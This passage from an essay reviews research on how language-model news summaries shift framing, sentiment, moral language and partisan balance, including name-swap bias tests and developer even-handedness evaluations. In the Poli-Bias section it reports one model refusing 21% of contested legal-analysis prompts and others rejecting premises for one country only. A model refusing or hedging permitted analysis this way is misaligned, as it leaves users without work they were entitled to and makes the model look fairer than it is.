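Length could explain some of the framing. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, both far longer than a normal one-sentence summary, and each extra sentence is another chance to interpret the event. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length is unlikely to explain all of it.

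### What a label of "framed" leaves open

FIFO's labels record whether a summary is framed, not whether its framing differs from the article's. If a BBC article presents a strike as a threat to the economy, a summary that repeats this counts as framed and one that removes it counts as unframed, although only the second has changed the article's framing. The human summaries of the same articles help by showing how much framing a person would include. But a model could match the human rate and still frame different articles. It could also frame the same articles in favour of the other side, and the yes-or-no label wouldn't record the difference.

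Using a single correction for all systems is also a problem, but the 320 expert labels come to about 12 per system, too few for separate corrections. For example, the jury might mark 60% of summaries as framed for each of two systems. If experts would confirm 90% of those labels for system A and find framing in 10% of its other summaries, but the figures for system B were 65% and 20%, the true rates would be 58% for A and 47% for B. The shared correction would give 53% for both. Models also wrote all 320 summaries, so the corrected rate for human writers depends on the jury making the same errors with human prose. If polished chatbot prose looks more framed to the jury than to experts, part of the gap between models and people is an artefact.

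Pastorino and Moosavi took the summaries from two collections published in 2024, which include systems as old as GPT-2, so the benchmark's rates should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. The benchmark does support the claims that a fluent and accurate summary can add an interpretation and that some models did so more often than people did.

### When a summary changes the sentiment

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared each summary with its source, but they used a much narrower definition of framing. GPT-4o-mini labelled both texts as positive, neutral or negative, and a different label counted as a change of framing:

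framing-change rate = summaries whose label differs from the source's ÷ all summaries.

Six models summarized 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American broadcaster NPR, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. On average, the summaries changed the label of 26.42% of the texts. A first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only four of the models and reported an average of 21.86%. The two added models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the label of 46% and 42% of the interviews, which raises the average for interviews alone to about 30%.

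When the four original models summarized interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative. Between 7% and 9% of summaries turned a neutral interview negative, and 9% to 13% turned a negative one neutral. Changes from positive to negative, or the reverse, were very rare.

Some of the changes must be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it made errors at that rate independently on a source and its summary, it would report a change in about 15% of cases where the sentiment had stayed the same. Two of the models had measured rates of change just under 15% on reviews. A misleading passage that appears in both source and summary will often cause the same error twice, which reduces the number of false changes. But Alessa and colleagues checked the labels only on reviews, and news interviews are probably harder to label, since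 a calm discussion of a massacre could reasonably be called neutral or negative.

A peer reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison and that some shifts in tone may be sound editorial judgment. The researchers replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The first answer is convincing but the second isn't. As the editor handling the paper pointed out, there would be no point in summarizing an interview if all its parts were equally valid.

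The definition misses too much when events are contested. The steelworks report and the welder and lorry summaries would all count as negative, so the measure would show no change of framing in either summary.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether models rely too much on the start of a text. They split each source into thirds and used a program to turn each third, and the summary, into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, which happened in 10.12% of cases. They acknowledge that this threshold is a rule of thumb. An interview's opening also often introduces the whole subject, so a good summary ought to resemble it. If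 the effect is real, however, whoever arranges the source has some influence over which acts the summary includes.

They tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every problem. The results for Llama 3 8B on the reviews show the trade-offs:

| Method | Sentiment changed | Beginning favoured |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
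| Summarize each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and omit nothing | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The best result for sentiment is an improvement of nine summaries in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The method would also be a poor one for news, because a model that avoids negative words will have trouble reporting violence such as a beating.

### The purchase experiment

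Alessa and colleagues then tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. The published abstract gives the increase as 32%, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

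The researchers chose summaries that had turned neutral or negative reviews positive, so the result shows that a large error can change a decision but doesn't estimate the effect of a typical summary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the changed sentiment from the effect of brevity. That would take a third group reading short summaries that kept the reviewer's complaints. Choosing a headset also differs greatly from deciding who started a fight, where many readers already have a side.

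### Keeping the moral language

Much of the blame in a news article comes from its moral vocabulary, a good deal of which is in quotations. If campaigners call a climate plan a betrayal and the summary says they "criticized the plan", the summary reports the disagreement without its force. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) tested five prompts for preserving such language in summaries of up to 200 words. They used 60 articles from a collection in which people had marked the morally loaded words.

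The plain prompt asked only for a summary, and a second prompt also asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three prompts added a list of moral words to keep. The summarizing model made one list, a smaller model trained on the human markings made another, and the third was the human markings themselves. The table gives averages per summary for Llama 3 70B, with both ratings out of 5.

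| Prompt | Moral words kept | Quotations | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 1.2 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Asks for moral framing | 6.5 | 1.3 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model's own list | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Trained model's list | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Human list | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The original articles averaged 4.3 quotations. Standard quality scores hardly changed when the prompt included a list. The eight experts, who rated 24 articles between them, clearly preferred each of the four other prompts to the plain one, but the differences among the four were not significant. The human list preserved the most words but scored no higher than the trained model's list, and the number of moral words kept in a summary did not predict how crowd workers rated it.

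Asking for moral framing also led the model to add some. When experts explained their preferences, 23% of their remarks on summaries with the model's own list were complaints that it had put moral language into neutral passages, compared with 14% for the simple request and about 2% for the trained model's list. A model told to look for moral judgments seems prone to adding them, which could turn a plain report of a killing into an accusation.

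Liscio and colleagues want summaries to preserve the writer's intent, which means calibrating them to the source's wording. They acknowledge that this can also preserve stereotypes, and suggest offering readers a neutral version alongside. They do not count separately whose moral language is kept. A summary of the steelworks report that kept "revenge" but dropped the guards' fear for their lives would score well for keeping moral words even though it was unbalanced. An audit of summaries of contested events would have to count the quotations kept for each side.

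### Several sources at once

Chatbots often combine several articles, so a model can also favour one source over another. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families groups of articles about the same event. The 181 events had 742 articles, with at least one from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet each time. Five measures assessed the summaries:

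- the share of sentences with neutral sentiment
- the gap between the most and the least represented political leaning
- how far the mix of leanings departs from that of the sources
- the share of the people, places and organizations in the sources that the summary mentions
- how closely the sentiment towards the two most frequent of these matches the sources

No model family did well on all five, and medium-sized models generally had the best balance. When the sources were evenly split, a classifier rated only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content as centrist, against an expected 33%. Most models' summaries had too much right-leaning content, although those from the smaller Qwen models leaned left.

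These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. Outlets of every leaning report the same basic facts, and a sentence that contains only those facts has no obvious leaning. The low figure for the centre could mean that models drop centrist reporting, or that the classifier seldom recognizes it in a summary. Running the classifier on human-written summaries of the same articles would help to distinguish these explanations. The source labels are also ratings of whole outlets and may not fit a particular article.

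Prompts that asked for fairness changed the first three measures, though not always for the better. In all three families, they reduced the share of people and organizations mentioned, so asking for balance also left out some of those involved. The match in sentiment towards the main parties hardly changed under any prompt. This measure is the closest to perceived hostility, and Huang and colleagues recommend checking it after the summary is written.

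Putting the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles first made no significant difference to quality or to any of the five measures. This is compatible with the finding that models favour the start of a text, because a model may draw evenly on all its sources and still rely on the opening of each. Order could still affect attribution, since none of the five measures records whether the summary begins with the stones or with the beating.

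### Why resembling an outlet is weak evidence of slant

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether "neutral" summaries resemble one side's coverage more than the other's. They had four models summarize centrist reports on 1,018 political events, then measured each summary's cosine similarity to a left-leaning and a right-leaning article on the same event.

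Most summaries were about equally close to the left and the right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly closer to the right than the others, but its largest difference, from GPT-4o mini, was 0.005 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The standardized effect was 0.14. If the differences follow a normal distribution, Gemini's summary would be the more right-leaning of the two in about 56 of 100 events, compared with 50 by chance. Zhang and colleagues also describe the summaries most similar to both sides as closer to the right, but in the next sentence they conclude that the best summaries align with the left, so that part of the analysis is hard to use.

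The method has a deeper problem, because a summary may get its resemblance from the centrist article. The change would be

(summary's similarity to the right − to the left) − (article's similarity to the right − to the left).

Suppose a summary scores 0.80 for similarity to the right-leaning article and 0.78 to the left-leaning one, so it seems to lean right by 0.02. If the centrist article scored 0.85 and 0.82, that article leaned right by 0.03, and the model has moved the account slightly to the left. Comparing the four models with one another avoids some of this difficulty because they all summarized the same reports, but it cannot show which model is neutral.

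Even a corrected score would mix slant with everything else that makes two texts alike, such as names, places, length and style. "Guards attacked strikers" and "Strikers attacked guards" share every word, and the older models tested on such pairs rated a sentence with the roles reversed as closer to the original than a paraphrase was. A summary could adopt the left-leaning outlet's account of who started the violence and still score as closer to the right-leaning outlet's article because both mention the same street, hospital and welder.

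## Whether the shift depends on who the parties are

If a model's summaries of thousands of articles favour one party, the model may be treating that party better, or the articles about each party may differ. For example, browser summaries toned down praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, but the original articles about the two parties already differed.

A name-swap test removes that difference. It gives the model the same text with the parties' names exchanged and compares the outputs. Take an invented report that would be believable either way round:

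> **Original:** A Greek patrol boat fired on a Turkish trawler on Friday, wounding two fishermen. Greece said the trawler had tried to ram the boat. Turkey denied it.
>
> **Swapped:** A Turkish patrol boat fired on a Greek trawler on Friday, wounding two fishermen. Turkey said the trawler had tried to ram the boat. Greece denied it.

Suppose the model summarizes the original as "A Greek patrol boat wounded two Turkish fishermen" and the swapped version as "Two Greek fishermen were wounded by gunfire at sea". Both summaries are faithful, but the second leaves out who fired. The two sources differ only in the names, so the difference between the summaries comes from the names or from chance. The comparison has to be between the two shooters. Comparing how Greece is described in each summary would tell us little, because Greece fires in one version and gets hurt in the other.

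Chance can account for much of the difference between two summaries, because even a model that always takes the most probable word can answer differently after a trivial change to the prompt. Suppose someone tests 100 such reports, summarizing each once with a Greek shooter and once with a Turkish one. In 22 of them, the summary names the shooter only when the shooter is Greek, in 6 only when the shooter is Turkish, and in 72 the two summaries agree, so 28% of the pairs differ. To estimate how much of this is chance, the tester can repeat the test with a harmless edit instead of the swap, such as moving "on Friday" to the start of the sentence. If 12 of these pairs differ, 6 in each direction, then the swap accounts for about 28 − 12 = 16 percentage points.

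Counting the direction also gives 22 − 6 = 16, because chance differences tend to cancel. The two counts would disagree if the names helped Greece in half the reports and Turkey in the other half. Those effects would also cancel, so only the first count would show that names mattered.

Swapping the parties makes some events implausible. Protesters hardly ever fire rubber bullets at officers, so hedging a claim that they did would be reasonable and wouldn't show that a model favours protesters. For such events, it is better to keep the police and change who the protesters are, for example from climate activists to farmers.

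### Biden and Trump in the same articles

Before chatbots were common, Zhou and Tan (2023) tested how swapping politicians' names changes news summaries in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*. They collected news articles from 2020 and 2021, of which 157,648 mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each politician's name with the other's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and had four programs summarize the original and altered articles. PreSumm copies whole sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet write their own.

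Zhou and Tan compared summaries of the same article before and after swapping one politician for another. They measured how similar the two summaries were and, allowing for length, how often each named the politician and used "Vice President" and "administration". The three programs that write their own sentences named Trump less often than they named the other presidents in the same articles. They also used "administration" less often with him, which makes a government's decisions look like one man's. Most of the programs associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Swapping changed the summaries most when the article was mainly about the politician.

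Some of this probably reflects old training data. The programs had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015, when Trump had never held office and Biden was vice president for most of the period.

The study also has weaknesses as a name-swap test. It replaced one person and left everyone else unchanged, so an article about Trump's impeachment trial in 2020 would have become one about a trial of Biden that never happened. It included no neutral edit as a control, although the swaps with Obama and Bush partly serve as one. The paper reports the direction of each difference and whether it was statistically significant, but readers have to get the sizes from its published code. With more than 80,000 articles, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

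Zhou and Tan deliberately leave open how an ideal summarizer would treat the two versions. Summaries calibrated to the source's wording should differ only in the name, but summaries calibrated to the evidence could reasonably differ in other ways, because the model may have information about one politician that is untrue of the other.

### When the articles are lopsided already

In *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) explain that bias in a set of articles can easily be mistaken for bias in the model that summarizes them. In two standard news collections, male words made up 62% (CNN/Daily Mail) and 74% (XSum) of the gendered words in the articles. A common measure of bias uses an even split as its baseline, so a summarizer that merely kept the articles' proportions would count as biased.

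Comparing the summaries with the articles' own proportions wouldn't fully solve the problem. The articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family, so the summaries might differ because of topic rather than gender. Reports on a war have the same problem if, for example, one side mostly bombs from the air and the other mostly plants mines.

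Steen and Markert therefore edited the articles. They took 683 newswire stories in which linguists had already marked every name and pronoun that referred to the same person, and changed first names and pronouns so that each person appeared once as a man and once as a woman. They repeated this ten times with new names, and had six models summarize the results. To measure whether gender affected who got a mention, they used

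inclusion bias = (odds of a mention for one gender ÷ odds for the other) − 1.

A person's gender made almost no difference to whether the summary mentioned them. The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, where an even-handed model would score 0.

The models did worse with people who were not in the edited article. Of the names that Llama 2 13B added, a program classed 300 as male and 32 as female. Many were the real names of politicians whom Steen and Markert had renamed, so the model had apparently recognized the old story and restored the original name. A version of BART also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 33 times when describing appointments to powerful positions, and never "first man" or "first male".

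Steen and Markert's study is the best-controlled evidence here on summaries, and it found little unequal treatment of men and women in what the models kept. But the models they tested are old, and men and women are not parties to a dispute. Steen and Markert also warn that models may select content less evenly when they have to combine several documents.

### Sixty-one crimes and 32 pairs of countries

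*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applied the name swap to international conflicts. Its 61 scenarios, written with help from researchers in international law, cover war crimes (28), crimes against humanity (19), genocide (6), aggression (5) and violations of maritime law (3). In one, a country's forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. The two versions of each scenario differ only in which country attacks and which is the target. Both are set in 2028, in towns with names like Eastville, so that neither matches a real event.

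Sixteen of the 32 country pairs are contested, meaning that the countries have fought recently, like Russia and Ukraine, or are in political tension, like China and the United States. The other 16 are controls: eight pairs of real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight pairs of invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, each answered 600 contested pairs of prompts and 200 control pairs, or 5,600 pairs in total. The prompts asked them to classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker or argue the target's case. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the judge and compared the two answers in each pair on five dimensions:

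- framing: loaded or neutral words, such as "collateral damage" or "civilian casualties"
- severity: how serious the act sounds, including hedges such as "may constitute violations"
- argument: how many arguments each side gets, and how detailed they are
- normative reasoning: which legal standards the answer applies
- attribution: who bears responsibility, as in "forces committed" or "violations occurred"

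The judge scored each dimension from 0 (no difference in treatment) to 3 (a significant difference, such as opposite legal conclusions), so a pair could score up to 15. It scored every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and the final score was the average of the two.

A pair that scored 5.5 illustrates the scale. Mistral Small 3.2 had to classify the recruitment of 3,500 children by an enemy army. Its two answers opened almost identically, but the model went on to discuss possible genocide when Azerbaijan was the recruiter and the children were Armenian, and not when Armenia was the recruiter.

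| Model | Contested pairs | Controls | Gap | Premise rejected for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

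All seven models treated contested pairs less evenly than controls, and none of the gaps is plausibly due to chance. Scores from a second judge, GLM-4.7, were higher throughout but also showed a gap for every model. The severity ratings, which need no judge, also differed more between the two versions on contested pairs (0.37 points) than on controls (0.22).

### How much of the score comes from the names

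Most of each score has nothing to do with countries, so the scores by themselves are misleading. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the first line of some prompts, to "Please consider the following scenario:", and kept the countries in place. The answers to the original and reworded prompts still differed by 2.54 points on contested scenarios, and only 7% of all such pairs scored zero. Exchanging the countries in the same contested scenarios gave a score of 3.78, so the exchange itself added 1.24 points. On controls, it added 0.57 points.

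About two thirds of the 3.78 points would therefore have appeared without exchanging the names. Another 0.57 may come from exchanging any two names, which leaves roughly 0.67 for the rivalry between these countries. Abboud and colleagues call the gap over controls a conservative estimate, because exchanging names adds something even on controls. But the reworded prompts also differed slightly more on contested scenarios than on controls (2.54 against 2.25), which would inflate the gap if that difference is real.

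For the two Qwen models, much of the gap comes from answers that dispute the question. When the question had Saudi Arabia dropping the 2,000-pound bomb on Yemeni civilians, Qwen3.5-397B went straight to the legal analysis. When the countries were swapped, it first objected that Yemen's forces have no means of dropping such bombs, then reached the same legal conclusion. The objection may well be right, but it makes only Yemen's attack sound hypothetical.

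Qwen3.5-122B's score on contested pairs falls from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its overall control score of 2.85, if we exclude the pairs in which an answer rejected the premise. Telling the model to assume that all stated facts were accurate also lowered its score, by 1.08. Moving the scenarios to 2023, a year the training data cover, raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 1.19. The problem is still real, because a user who asks about one country gets a different answer from a user who asks about the other. But the remedy would be to train the model to accept hypothetical cases, which would not correct a preference for one side.

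Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is, because a model that refused everything in the same way would score close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score on contested pairs, but it refused 21% of those prompts outright, usually in both versions.

### Which countries came out better

The total score measures the size of a difference but not which side it favours. Abboud and colleagues assessed the direction separately and found that one country came out clearly better in 69% of contested pairs. Among those pairs, the answers favoured Israel over Iran in 89% of cases, South Korea over North Korea in 89%, Ukraine over Russia in 86% and the United States over China in 76%. The direction for Israel and Palestine was not robust, because rewording the judge's prompt reversed it. Small leanings mean little, since even the invented Aurelia did better than the equally invented Ferrum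 in 28 of 37 cases.

The judge might be biased for or against these countries. To test this, Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries in 1,050 pairs with "Country X" and "Country Y", and also replaced capitals, leaders and other identifying details. Scores for contested pairs fell by only 0.25 points, against 0.05 for invented countries, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Which side the results favoured was less stable. The share favouring Israel fell from 78% to 50%, and the share favouring Ukraine fell from 82% to 72%. This doesn't prove that the judge was biased, because hiding the names also removes knowledge that a judge may legitimately use. But it does make the evidence about who benefits from unequal treatment weaker than the evidence that unequal treatment occurs.

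Framing contributed most to the gap between controls and contested pairs, rising by an average of 0.31 points, followed by attribution (0.25) and severity (0.24). Argument had the highest scores, but they were nearly as high on controls (1.00) as on contested pairs (1.18), so they mostly reflect ordinary variation between long answers. The three dimensions that rose most are also the most relevant to drift in a summary, since they cover loaded words, who seems responsible and how firmly the text states a violation. The attribution result is the least certain of the three, because the judge agreed with human annotators least on this dimension (a weighted kappa of 0.38).

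None of the four tasks is summarization. A model defending an attacker can draw on everything it has learned about that country, while a summarizer is limited by the article. Steen and Markert's result on who gets a mention suggests that this limit helps. I therefore expect smaller differences in summaries than in legal arguments, but this is a guess based on older models and a different kind of group. The objection about Yemen's bombs may apply to summaries more directly, since a model that treats one version of a news report as doubtful could hedge its summary or add a correction.

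### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

The large developers have published tests of political even-handedness, but these tests swap political opinions rather than the parties to an event. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic asked about in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A grading model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason.

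The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so on this test too, only scores above that baseline indicate bias. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did, but the five questions on each topic are not exact counterparts, so part of that difference may come from the questions. The test also excludes web search, which chatbots need for most summaries of current news. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to this test but gives no new scores.

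Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to a swap. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A pair passes as even-handed if both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, and agreed with GPT-5's grades on 92% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked.

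Scores have since risen close to the maximum. In a run from September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The next generation, Claude 5.5, scored 99% in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The editorial found no information on the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. In the site's own test of 36 mirrored pairs, a judge from another company rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

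The prompts in such a test contain no report to summarize, so a model could score 99% and still write summaries that leave out one country's shooters more often than another's. Anthropic's 2025 test also dealt mainly with American politics.

### A name-swap test for conflict summaries

Nobody appears to have run a controlled name-swap test on current models' summaries of armed conflicts. The existing studies suggest how to build one.

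The reports should describe acts that either party could have committed. People who don't know which version is the original could rate how believable each one is, and researchers would drop reports whose two versions get different ratings. Cities, leaders and weapons have to be changed along with the names, or replaced with neutral terms. Famous events are unsuitable because a model may recognize them and restore the real attacker, much as Llama 2 restored the real politicians. Invented reports in the style of a news agency would avoid this, and real reports published after the model was trained would make it less likely.

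The model would then summarize several versions of each report, more than once each:

| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Original | The starting point |
| Parties exchanged | Shows whether treatment depends on who acts |
| Original with a harmless edit | Shows how much summaries vary anyway |
| Invented countries, both ways round | Shows the effect of exchanging names without a history |
| Original with an instruction to accept the stated facts | Shows how much comes from doubts about the story |

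The measures should compare parties in the same role. Actor retention would show whether summaries name a Greek attacker as often as a Turkish one. The same comparison works for ascribed intent, the certainty of each accusation and the number of denials kept. Huang and colleagues compared the sentiment towards each party with that of the sources, but it could instead be compared between versions. Scorers should see "Country X" and "Country Y" in place of the parties' names. Refusals and added corrections need separate counts, since averaging them with the rest would hide where the difference comes from.

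Such a test needs many reports. Suppose that chance makes 12% of summary pairs differ, and that the names add another 5 percentage points, all in one direction. Detecting the names' effect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, would take about 530 independent reports for a single pair of parties. Summarizing one report 530 times would not work, because all the summaries would share that report's quirks.

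The invented countries also show which country the model treats differently. In the example of the 100 reports, the summaries might name the shooter in 80 cases when the shooter is Greek and in 64 when the shooter is Turkish. If they name an invented country's shooter in 80 cases, the model is leaving out Turkish shooters it would normally name. If they do so in 64, it is naming Greek shooters it would normally leave out.

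## Who judges the shift: annotators, social groups and model judges

A name-swap test produces pairs of summaries, and someone must then judge which attacker seems worse in each pair. Researchers usually use two or three annotators, or a model judge checked against a small panel. This works well when most people read a text the same way, but people who care about the parties to an event often disagree about how a text portrays them.

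### Same footage, different events

In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in an unusually rough game of American football. Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg, and each college's press blamed the other side. For *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who noted every rule violation they saw.

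| Average number of breaches seen | By Dartmouth's team | By Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups agreed about Princeton's conduct but not Dartmouth's. Princeton students called about twice as many of Dartmouth's breaches flagrant as mild, while Dartmouth students split them about evenly. In an earlier questionnaire, 86% of Princeton students said that Dartmouth had started the rough play, compared with 36% of Dartmouth students. One Dartmouth alumnus saw so few breaches in the film that he thought somebody had cut part of it, and he asked for that part.

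Hastorf and Cantril concluded that no single game existed "out there" for people to observe. This conclusion goes further than their data, since both groups counted about the same number of breaches by Princeton. The referees penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, so the Princeton students may have been more accurate. The students also had weeks to read their own side's newspapers, which could have taught them what to look for.

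*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by varying what people believed about the event. Participants acted as jurors in a case that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration, and everyone watched the same video. Half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from serving. The footage came from a different protest, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, and a pretest with judges and lawyers had confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

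What people saw depended on whether the protesters' cause suited their values. Egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians who were told the protesters had the same cause disagreed sharply about facts, such as whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed in their faces. People with the same values also disagreed if they were told different causes. This was in effect a name-swap test on human viewers, because the images stayed the same and only the protesters' cause changed.

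Most readers of a summary have only somebody's account of the event, not footage. To study how people judge such accounts, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Before watching, pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility on average, and pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

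| | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that seemed favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that seemed unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |

Each side thought that the same programmes favoured the other. This may be partly because the two sides had different ideas of fair coverage, but they also reported different content, as the last two rows of the table show. The effect seems to depend on strong feelings. Vallone and colleagues had found no such pattern in pilot studies of articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, when most participants no longer felt strongly about the election between them.

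The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli group's than to the pro-Arab group's. Averaging the two partisan groups gives 4.8, almost the "fair" point of 5. A researcher therefore can't find out what neutral readers see by averaging the ratings of equal numbers of partisans from each side.

These experiments also show that people's judgements depend on what they are asked. People tended to accuse the other side when asked who broke the rules, and to think a report was unfair to their own side when asked whether it was fair. An annotator who answers "Does this summary favour the police?" is judging the text against a private idea of fairness, so that question is a poor substitute for asking what the police seem to have done and why.

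### What to ask annotators

Four kinds of task are common. The examples refer to the steelworks report, in which strikers threw stones at a lorry and guards beat strikers the next day.

| Task | Example | Main weakness for measuring drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one text | How hostile do the guards seem, from 1 to 5? | People use the scale differently |
| Compare source and summary blind | In which text do the guards seem more hostile, A or B? | Makes people notice wording that a normal reader would pass over |
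| Mark words | Which words are slanted? | An omission leaves nothing to mark |
| Rate each party on several questions | How far did the guards mean harm? Are they to blame? How certain is that? The same for the strikers | Slow, and one answer may influence the next |

Marking words shows exactly where annotators see a problem, but they often choose different words. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three annotators marked biased words in short statements about abortion and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. All three marked 119 words, and they discussed another 97 that only two had marked. In one sentence about the anti-abortion movement, one annotator had marked "on abortion rights", while the others had marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". After discussion, they kept the latter two. Even between the two most experienced annotators,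 agreement was only 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha).

When annotators discuss their disagreements, they can correct mistakes, but they can also hide real differences in interpretation behind a single label. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers labelled texts about Israel and the Palestinians as unbiased, unclear or biased against one or more sides. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.68 and settled the remaining cases in weekly meetings, much as FIFO's two experts did with doubtful summaries. A good kappa shows that these three people read the texts similarly. If they all sympathized with the same side, kappa might be even higher, but the labels would be a less useful guide to how other readers see the texts.

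The best way to measure drift in agency and intent seems to be to have one random group read the source and another read the summary, then have both groups rate each party. This is close to normal reading, since few people who read a summary go on to read the article. Blind comparison is more sensitive and suits small changes in wording, such as "may" becoming "is".

### Rating blame in reports of murdered women

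The most detailed ratings of this kind come from Italy. Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dead or Murdered?*, selected 400 sentences from news reports of femicide, the killing of women in gender-based violence. They had 240 university students rate the sentences on one of three questions:

- focus: who or what gets most of the attention?
- cause: who or what brought about the death?
- blame: whom or what does the sentence accuse?

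Students gave separate scores from 0 to 5 to the murderer, the victim, an object such as a gun, an emotion such as jealousy, and nobody, except where an option made no sense for the question. For example, "Blinded by jealousy, he killed her" presents the man as the cause but puts some of the blame on his jealousy. To limit the strain of reading about murder, each student answered only one of the three questions, about 50 sentences. Ten students answered each question for each of the eight blocks of sentences, making 240 students in total.

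Grammar had a large effect on focus. Sentences with an active verb of killing averaged 3.90 for focus on the murderer, compared with 1.95 for passive sentences and 1.87 for those with an intransitive verb such as "died". In the American experiment on police killings, the plain passive made no clear difference. The two results are compatible because attention to the killer is not the same as blame, and because the Italian sentences came from real articles and differed in more than grammar.

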